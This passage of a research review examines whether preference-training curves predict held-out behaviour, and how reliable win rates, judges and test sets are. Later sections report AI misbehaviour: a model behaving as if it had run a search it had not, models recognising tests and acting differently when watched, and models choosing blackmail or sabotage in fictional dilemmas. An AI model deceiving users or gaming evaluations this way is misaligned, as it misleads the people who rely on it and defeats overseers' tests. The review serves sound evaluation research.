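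$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim q}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

Only the second formula involves text that the model has written. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) treats ranking accuracy as an estimate of how often a model's ordering agrees with a reference ordering on a specified distribution of pairs, not as a complete measure of alignment. The same model can score differently on a different set of pairs. The values of the two formulas need not rise together, so only experiments can show whether they do.

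### The argument for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath, who had both worked on Chen and colleagues' study of ranking accuracy, give a theoretical reason to treat win rate as the standard. They start from the way preference data arise: someone draws a prompt and two responses, and a judge picks one. An evaluation that respects this process should meet two conditions:

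- **Preferences.** A model should score higher for writing responses that the judge is more likely to prefer.
- **Prevalences.** Each prompt and comparison response should count in proportion to how often it occurs.

They prove that only forms of win rate meet both, including forms that apply an increasing function to the preference probability before averaging.

The DPO loss doesn't belong to this family, because it depends only on the responses in the recorded pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the judge always prefers A to B and B to C. The reference model writes each a third of the time, and the dataset contains only one pair, with A chosen and B rejected. The table compares two trained models at a beta of 1. Win rates are measured against the reference model, and identical responses count as half a win.

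| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| DPO loss | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Change in chosen log-probability | +0.59 | −1.31 |
| Win rate | 67% | 23% |

The loss and the margin both look better for the model that writes the worst response 90% of the time. The drop in chosen log-probability would be a warning sign here, but it would have been just as large if the probability had moved to a response better than A.

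Zhang and Ranganath classify training methods by whether they optimise a win rate. RLHF does, while DPO, IPO and supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses do not. Improving DPO's loss therefore doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, and they advise developers to choose checkpoints by a measure other than the loss.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and an oracle judge, whose preferences were defined as the truth. Methods that optimise win rate directly fell short of their theoretical advantage because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure win rate, but not to expect that optimising it directly will train a better model.

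The conclusion also depends on how well the two conditions hold. If the judge favours long answers, longer answers raise the win rate. Weighting prompts by prevalence means that rare failures barely affect the win rate. If unsafe requests make up 1% of prompts, a model that goes from refusing all of them to refusing none can lose at most one percentage point of win rate. A developer who cares about refusals needs a separate test for them, with its own distribution of prompts. The proof also applies to the exact win rate, not an estimate from a few hundred answers and a fallible judge.

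### A peak at middling likelihood

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues made the most detailed early comparison of likelihood with generated answers. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs that included code, safety and tool use. Each run lasted at most one epoch and used DPO, IPO or a hinge loss, with six settings for each loss. The hinge loss was a version of SLiC applied to the raw gap, with an added term that penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

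The researchers measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token of chosen responses in the validation set, without subtracting the reference model's value. To measure behaviour, they sampled answers to 433 prompts, including coding, reasoning and closed questions. A reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a "win probability".

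Average win probability differs slightly from a win rate because it gives more weight to larger leads, so a model can raise it without winning more comparisons.

Win probability was highest at moderate values of the chosen likelihood. A quadratic curve's typical error was 24% lower than a straight line's for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. An extra parameter always improves a fit somewhat, but rarely by this much. The pattern also held for win probability against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models. However, many of the plotted points were checkpoints from the same runs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

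A wide gap between the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods was no better a predictor. The best checkpoints fell somewhere in the middle of both ranges, rather than combining the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected one. In DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, very large gaps coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the first pass over the data at a batch size of 32. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues similarly found that win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and this result extends theirs to larger models and a different judge.

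#### Facts and conversation

The relationship was different for factual recall, where models with higher chosen likelihoods scored better on Natural Questions Open and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Shi and colleagues first scored answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, which penalises a conversational style. When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while a model with a middling likelihood answered correctly in two full sentences and scored 8.7%. When GPT-4o judged correctness instead, scores rose, but the trend remained similar.

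So a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses could accompany both better answers to open-ended requests and worse recall of facts in the same model, which means no single target for the curve would suit both uses.

The likelihood was still informative within a given setting. Shi and colleagues added a supervised term to DPO, testing several weights and three values of beta. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the chosen likelihood. Runs on the private dataset that reached similar likelihoods also tended to have similar win probabilities and similarly varied outputs. The likelihood would therefore help a developer who already knew the best range for a particular model and dataset, but finding that range requires sampling answers.

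### Two signs of decline in the next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues suggest that a moderate fall in chosen likelihood helps because it lets the model use other reasonable wordings. They propose watching the ten most likely next tokens at each position to detect when the fall has gone too far. One sign of trouble is a fall in the entropy across those tokens, which means the model increasingly favours a few of them. The other is a fall in their total probability, which means the model chooses more often from the thousands of less likely tokens.

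The following example uses three tokens instead of ten. Token A is the one in the chosen response. The entropy calculation rescales the three probabilities so they add up to one and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Stage | A | B | C | All other tokens | Entropy of the top three | Total probability of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Moderate fall | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 0.98 |
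| Too far, concentrated | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Too far, spread out | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.57 | 0.80 |

Token A loses probability in every row after the first. While A is still the most likely token, its losses even out the distribution and entropy rises. Once B is much more likely than A, the distribution is concentrated again and entropy falls. In the last row, entropy keeps rising, and the problem is visible only in the shrinking total.

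The DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback followed the concentrated pattern. Entropy and win probability both rose at first and then fell, often turning at the same point. Meanwhile, the variety of word sequences across different answers kept growing, which Shi and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or nonsensical text. The early phase resembles the smoothing that *Differential Information Distribution* predicts for successful training, while the later phase resembles the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland observed.

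In the hinge runs, entropy kept rising as probability moved from the top ten tokens to less likely ones, and win probability declined. A model that samples unlikely tokens more often can switch languages in the middle of an answer. Shi and colleagues suspect that results differ between losses because of how each loss restrains the model, but they did not test this.

The evidence for falling entropy is broader than the evidence for shrinking total probability of the top ten tokens. Entropy also fell alongside win probability in some DPO and IPO runs with the 35B model on the private dataset. In the 7B runs on that dataset, entropy later rose as win probability recovered. None of these additional experiments showed the total probability shrinking, so the evidence for that sign comes mainly from the hinge runs with the 7B model on UltraFeedback.

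Shi and colleagues call both signs strong predictors of decline, but their evidence shows that the changes happened together. They read the turning points from plots of completed runs and did not report how often a turn in entropy came before the turn in win probability. During a run, a developer can't tell a lasting reversal from a brief dip until several more readings arrive.

Shi and colleagues propose stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they did not test this rule. The threshold is hard to choose because entropy may also be low at the start. In the example, a threshold of 1.2 would flag the model before any training. A threshold taken from another chart may also be on a different scale. Shi and colleagues give the highest possible entropy as 1, but with the base-2 logarithms they report using, ten equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3.32.

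### Agreement that ends as the model moves away

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through one epoch of DPO with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH. At each checkpoint they sampled 500 answers and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's answers. Both measures rose early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

The loss on both training and test pairs was still falling when the win rate peaked. The plots run from the start of training to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so a developer who kept that checkpoint would have trained past the best win rate.

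This comparison used new answers to prompts from the training set, so the model had already trained on other answers to the same prompts. Chen and colleagues also plotted both measures on the test set, but they based the conclusions in the main text on the training prompts.

#### Changing the strength of the reference model

In a second experiment, they scaled the part of the loss that comes from the reference model. With c for the rejected response's lead under the reference model, the modified loss is

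$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r) + \gamma c\big]\Big)$$

Ordinary DPO sets γ to 1, and setting γ to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The table shows how changing γ affects the worked pair from the first section, where c is 20 and beta is 0.1.

| γ | Weight on the pair at the start | Loss at which the two responses draw level |
|---|---|---|
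| 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A small γ makes training push hardest on the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, while a large γ makes training have little effect on most of them. Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. At values of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together as γ changed. Among models whose weights had moved far from the starting point, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

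They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. A model could in principle learn to classify recorded pairs very well and still write badly.

The early agreement is weaker evidence for ranking accuracy than it may appear. Almost any measure of learning improves at the start of a successful run, so two measures will correlate even if neither is a good guide to the other. The later divergence is more informative because it shows that one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Both experiments used one model and one dataset, and with 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The distance the weights have moved also has no common scale across models, so a developer can learn from this result that the agreement will end, but not when.

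#### A recent replication

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) repeated the comparison on the same dataset, Anthropic-HH, with held-out pairs. As a DPO model moved further from its reference model, its accuracy on those pairs kept improving, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined.

The experiment also included GRPO with a learned reward model, and its reward and win rate improved together over the whole range tested. The reward model scored answers that the current model had just written, so the average reward could reflect changes in the model's writing, unlike held-out preference accuracy, which was computed on fixed responses. At small KL divergences, before DPO's decline began, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence, so the comparison does not show that GRPO is better in general.

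#### Errors in both directions

Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss can also mean stopping too early. Barla and colleagues plotted evaluation loss and win rate during DPO training and found that higher losses went with better win rates, so training past the point of lowest loss gave a better checkpoint. In Chen and colleagues' run, by contrast, the loss was still falling after the win rate had peaked.

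A developer therefore can't correct for the problem by always stopping a little before or after the lowest loss.

Developers can monitor win rates during training by saving checkpoints and sampling answers from each, so Barla and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they say it cannot be done. The extra work this takes explains why likelihood measures remain popular.

### Choosing checkpoints by likelihood

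The best argument for likelihood measures is that they are repeatable. Scoring the same pairs with the same model gives the same number, apart from small numerical differences. *MixDPO* (2026) reports win rates and average raw gaps on 425 held-out examples, and recommends the gap because it requires neither sampling nor a judge.

A repeatable measurement still has some noise, because another 425 pairs would give a different average. More importantly, a precise measurement of the gap may still be a poor estimate of the win rate. If the gap grows while answers get worse, repeating the measurement will reinforce the mistaken conclusion that the model has improved.

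*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and selects every checkpoint by likelihood. It trains a model on several preference datasets in turn. After each stage, it keeps the checkpoint with the largest share of validation pairs whose margin is positive, using log-probabilities averaged over tokens. That checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next stage, so a poor choice affects every later stage. Training uses summed log-probabilities instead. Because summed and averaged margins can have opposite signs, the selection rule can reject a checkpoint for a change that improved the training objective.

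#### Scoring new answers with the implicit reward

A developer might hope to avoid the limits of recorded pairs by computing the implicit reward on answers the model has just written. The average of this reward has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\beta\big(\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\Big] = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and positive whenever the model has changed. A rising average therefore shows that the model has moved away from its reference, whether or not its answers have improved. The model has learned to produce text that the implicit reward scores highly, so the reward isn't an independent check on that text.

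Length can also explain some of the differences between answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues sampled answers to held-out prompts and used the answers' length to predict the log-ratio used to compute the implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation for their 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more when the KL budget was small. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization, so the models had exploited other features as well.

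#### A positive chosen reward

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or reward accuracy. It compared 16 DPO configurations, which differed in beta, learning rate and number of steps, on tau2-bench, which tests tool-using agents in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. One configuration improved results in all three of those areas. Another overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. A third lost much of its earlier ability in airlines and retail.

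The finding makes sense for tool use because a task may allow only a few correct calls, like a mathematics problem with few correct answers.

The rule gives the wrong result in some other cases. It would have passed the vision-language model that did worse on the POPE hallucination test after DPO, and flagged the models that refused more often after training on CHES-filtered pairs.

The rule can also fail to detect a mismatch between training and use. An earlier version of the tool-calling agent trained on pairs without a special prompt that the deployed agent received, and its average task reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Likelihoods computed on pairs without the prompt could not have shown how the agent would behave with it.

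#### Perfect training measures, unchanged answers

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a clearer case of the curves failing to predict held-out behaviour. The developers used DPO in three attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, and all three failed. In the second, which used on-policy data, the training margin reached 1.0 and reward accuracy came close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests and the developers saw no change in its free writing.

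The margin can grow while refusals remain rare. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of one in a million and training makes it 1,000 times more likely. At a beta of 0.1, this adds 0.69 to the margin, but the model would still give that refusal only once in a thousand answers. The developers attribute the failure to a strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset. They also note that the margin compares two complete recorded answers, while the first token the model picks largely determines whether it will refuse.

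Sixteen requests are too few for a precise estimate. A model that refuses 17% of the time would refuse none of 16 requests in about one test out of 20. But the test was enough to show that the model did not refuse reliably, despite near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs. Together with the lost refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, this result shows that a training curve can look good while safety declines or does not change.

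### The nearest evidence from many runs

The examples so far come from a handful of runs or from plots without error rates. The closest large study, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026), compared ways of choosing a checkpoint, using 1,038 checkpoints from 75 completed supervised fine-tuning runs. The runs used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and most trained on small sets of mathematics problems.

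In the typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst, so the choice of checkpoint could matter. But picking the one with the lowest validation loss gave an average accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32 points lower). Selecting by loss reduced accuracy here because it picked checkpoints from too early in training.

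Chang and colleagues also tested two rules for choosing a checkpoint based on generated answers. The first picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second can be used without knowing the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint whose answers match these most often. The table shows each rule's gain over the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It covers the 60 mathematics runs with complete records and 12 new runs on common-sense questions.

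| Selection rule | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Both rules for choosing a checkpoint from generated answers clearly beat choosing by validation loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. The common-sense runs are especially useful because Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training and chose every checkpoint before looking at the test results.

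Varying the amount of validation data helps explain why selection by loss did badly. Going from 32 to about 300 mathematics examples improved the rule based on correct answers by 0.32 points and the agreement rule by 0.29, but improved selection by loss by only 0.05, with an interval that included zero. If noise had been the main problem, ten times as much data should have helped. Instead, the checkpoint with the lowest loss seems to have differed consistently from the one with the best answers. With a larger set of GSM8K questions, the comparison with the last checkpoint was inconclusive for all three rules.

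Generated answers can also mislead when a developer uses the same questions to choose a checkpoint and to report its accuracy. Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half and picked the most accurate checkpoint on the first half. This checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other. Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing a checkpoint that happened to suit the questions in the first half.

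These results apply only partly to DPO, because supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses and the tests had answers that a program could check. Keeping the last checkpoint may be a good default in the setting tested, but a poor one in a DPO run whose answers deteriorate before the first epoch ends.

### No known error rates for preference training

No published study of preference training appears to have fixed a likelihood threshold in advance, applied it to many runs and counted the false alarms and missed failures. Existing studies show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often. Researchers tend to write up runs with a striking failure or a successful remedy, so counting published examples would not give a reliable rate.

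A count of how often the curves predict held-out behaviour would need to separate three uses: choosing a checkpoint within one run, comparing runs with different settings, and deciding whether a model is good enough to use. A measure can work for one use and fail for another. For example, the likelihood of the chosen response might identify the best checkpoint in a run with one beta but be unreliable for comparing runs with different betas, because its best value differs for each beta.

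A study of this question would also need many failed runs. Suppose 8 of the 16 tool-calling configurations had failed and a rule had flagged all 8. A rule that misses 31% of failures would still flag all 8 about one time in 20. With 60 failures, only a rule that misses about 5% or less would flag them all that often. Chang and colleagues' 75 runs show that a study of this size is feasible for models with up to 14 billion parameters. For preference training, it would also require sampling and judging answers from every checkpoint, including those whose curves raised no concern.

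## How reliable are the held-out behavioural tests?

A win rate or refusal rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and it depends on the judge, the choice of prompts and whether the model behaves in the test as it would with users. When a curve and a behavioural test disagree, the test may be wrong.

### How far a win rate moves by chance

If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a 50% win rate on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45.6% to 54.4%. If a developer tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 500 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 3.2 points. The win rates of two equally good checkpoints would then differ by six points or more about 6% of the time.

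Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts helps, because some prompts are easy for both and others are hard for both. These shared effects cancel when the developer subtracts one result from the other, prompt by prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

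where s_d is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. Suppose the checkpoints win 53% and 50% of their comparisons with the same opponent, and get the same result on 80% of prompts. The standard error of the three-point lead is then 2.0 points instead of 3.2. For that lead to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the developer would need about 850 shared prompts, or about 2,130 per checkpoint with separate sets.

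*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends sampling several answers to each prompt, which averages out some of the randomness in generation. It advises against adjusting the sampling temperature to reduce the noise.

All of this assumes the prompts are independent. If 500 prompts consist of 100 requests in five wordings each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.9 points. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

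Detecting a large failure takes far fewer prompts. With 65 prompts per checkpoint, a drop as large as the one Razin and colleagues found in Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate would be more than three standard errors from zero. A small test can therefore detect a collapse, even though it can't show which of two good checkpoints is better.

### The best of several checkpoints

If a developer tests ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest win rate, that win rate tends to be too high, because the checkpoint was probably chosen partly by luck. If all ten are equally good and their win rates have independent standard errors of 2.2 points, the highest will be 3.4 points too high on average. If the checkpoints are tested on the same prompts and any two get the same result on 80% of them, they share part of the error, and the overestimate falls to about 2.2 points.

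Real training runs show the same effect. In a split-half test by Chang and colleagues, almost all of the gain disappeared on unseen questions. Even their agreement rule, which never uses the correct answers, gained 0.28 points on the questions used for selection and lost 0.03 on the others. On common-sense questions, increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 examples improved the rule based on correct answers by 0.87 points on an independent test, more than it did in mathematics.

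*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much scores on public leaderboards are inflated. Two models tied for first place at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and that score was probably 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues' correection repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks from the existing results and ranks the models again. It measures how much higher each sample's winner scores on that sample than on the full set, then rescales the average excess to the full number of tasks. In checks that picked the top model on half the tasks and rescored it on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same calculation would work on a table of checkpoints and prompts, although they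 tried it only on leaderboards.

Measuring the winner again on fresh samples is simpler. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search for better versions of the software that surrounds an agent. Three winning versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search selected them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In an earlier search, later versions had to beat one lucky score, and the next eight candidates failed to. Staged preference training carries a similar risk if each new checkpoint has to beat the best score so far.

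#### How published projects choose

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) chooses checkpoints on 64 prompts and evaluates them on 64 others. *PragReST* (2026), which uses GRPO to teach models to understand implied meanings, saves a checkpoint after every update. It keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a fixed set of questions, generated separately from the training data and with duplicates removed. Choosing checkpoints this way keeps selection bias out of the final test scores. But the selection score comes from the same judge as the training reward, so it could not detect a model that had learned to exploit that judge.

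*TrialJev* (2026), a model that matches patients to clinical trials, shows how unreliable it can be to select checkpoints by loss. The development set had only 15 patients, and the loss in one run varied between 0.54 and 1.04 across checkpoints. For a small version of the model, this method picked checkpoints with a loss close to chance, although accuracy in some runs later rose to 65–67%. The developers kept the selection rule they had fixed in advance and did not score the later checkpoints on the test set. They may have kept a poor checkpoint, but their test result was still a fair estimate of its performance.

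### Judges that reward length and formatting

Most win rates now come from language model judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, the answers had identical content but only one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. In others, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

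| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The order of the two answers hardly mattered. With 50 pairs, a length score can have a standard error of up to 0.14, so the small negative scores may be due to chance. Formatting can help a reader, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

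Newer models have this problem too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including length, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Skywork reward model were still highly susceptible to several of them.

A judge's bias toward length or formatting matters for preference training because training often changes both. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If training raises how often the model's answer is the longer one from 50% to 80%, its win rate rises from 50% to 62% without any gain in quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that more test items reduce sampling error but not the error from the judge, so adding prompts would not correct the inflated win rate.

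In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. In his safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and the wording of its instructions were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error of the safety score by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%.

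A judge can bias the choice of checkpoint if it reacts to an irrelevant feature that training has changed, such as response length. Being equally strict with every checkpoint doesn't distort the difference between them.

#### Agreement with people

Soumik's best configuration agreed with human labels on 71% of 400 comparisons, with ties allowed. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the answers against a rubric and reasoned step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. The same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

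Agreement can be much higher on narrower questions. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a judge model labelled stories for features such as genre, tone and completeness. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because its labels were compared with the combined human verdict, which varies less than any one person's. A developer can still apply this result by asking the judge whether an answer is a refusal, or is complete, as well as which of two answers is better.

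### Failures outside the test prompts

If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 500 will contain no failure about 61% of the time. A clean result on 500 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.6%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of counting how often it occurs. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, its log-probability gives the estimate directly, so a likelihood measure can reveal a risk that sampling would miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points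 out that the forecast can still be too low if users send a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

A different weakness of prompts chosen for their difficulty is that they can be poor predictors of whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, on which earlier models had misbehaved, with a simulation based on ordinary traffic. The simulation takes a real conversation up to a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Among the types of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts were close to chance, at 54%.

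The simulation also made large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Developers without private logs can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. With that data, the procedure correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases.

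### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell tests from real use with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89. Such studies may partly measure writing style, since the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variance in how test-like they seemed.

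A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites one experiment in which reasoning about being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate, and another in which it led models to take fewer covert actions. The effect can also go the other way. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that they were a capability test than when it reasoned that they were a safety test.

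A model's recognition of tests distorts comparisons between checkpoints mainly when it changes during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A refusal rate that climbs over the same period could reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

### What "held out" has to mean

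A test can lose its value even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. For comparison, they trained it on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

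| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models do equally well on this test, but they differed in a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. In that audit, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model whose training included the synthetic dilemmas, showed the same pattern. Its blackmail rate in the test was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training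 as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning at one company, and the audit covers a limited set of failures. But preference pairs built from cases like those in the test would create the same problem. Held-out pairs from the same generator would probably also show healthy margins, so the curves and the test could agree and both be wrong.

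A random split of the prompts is therefore not enough. A developer also has to hold out:

- **The kind of situation.** At least one test should use scenarios that differ in structure from the training data, not just in wording.
- **The decisions.** If a developer keeps changing the data or settings until a test score improves, the model is in effect training on that test.
- **The judge.** The final judge should not be the model that labelled the pairs or supplied the reward.
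- **Descriptions of the test.** Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study in which fine-tuning on documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested.

### Using both kinds of evidence in one run

A developer can use the curves to decide where to sample more heavily, but should also sample at fixed intervals, because some failures don't show up in the curves. Many teams still test mainly at the end of training. The Thinking Machines guide logs a held-out negative log-likelihood alongside the DPO measures during training, and afterwards runs benchmarks such as IFEval, which tests instruction following. Anthropic began running alignment assessments during training with Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues tracked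 four versions of a smaller model on several sets of tests throughout reinforcement learning.

A developer can use three separate sets of prompts. The first is small, perhaps 100 prompts, and the developer samples answers to it at regular intervals to catch a collapse. The developer uses a larger set to choose between the best few checkpoints, and a final set, used only once, to get the score to report. The developer should fix the alarm threshold in advance and confirm any alarm on new prompts, because ten independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

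The table lists four patterns in the curves, what might explain them and which sampled test would help to separate the explanations.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Sampled test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both log-probabilities fall | Probability is moving to other good answers, or to worse ones | Sample several answers per prompt from before and after the fall, and label each for what the pairs teach, such as refusing or being correct | If the rate of good answers holds, the fall is probably harmless; if it drops, go back to an earlier checkpoint |
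| Margins grow only on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly | Training is strengthening an existing habit such as style; the other pairs are mislabelled or too hard; or answers are improving without changing the order of those pairs | Compare new answers with the starting model's on prompts from both groups of pairs, matched for length and format | Gains on both groups mean the uncorrected order matters little; gains on the easy group alone call for fresh labels on the rest; gains that vanish after matching point to style |
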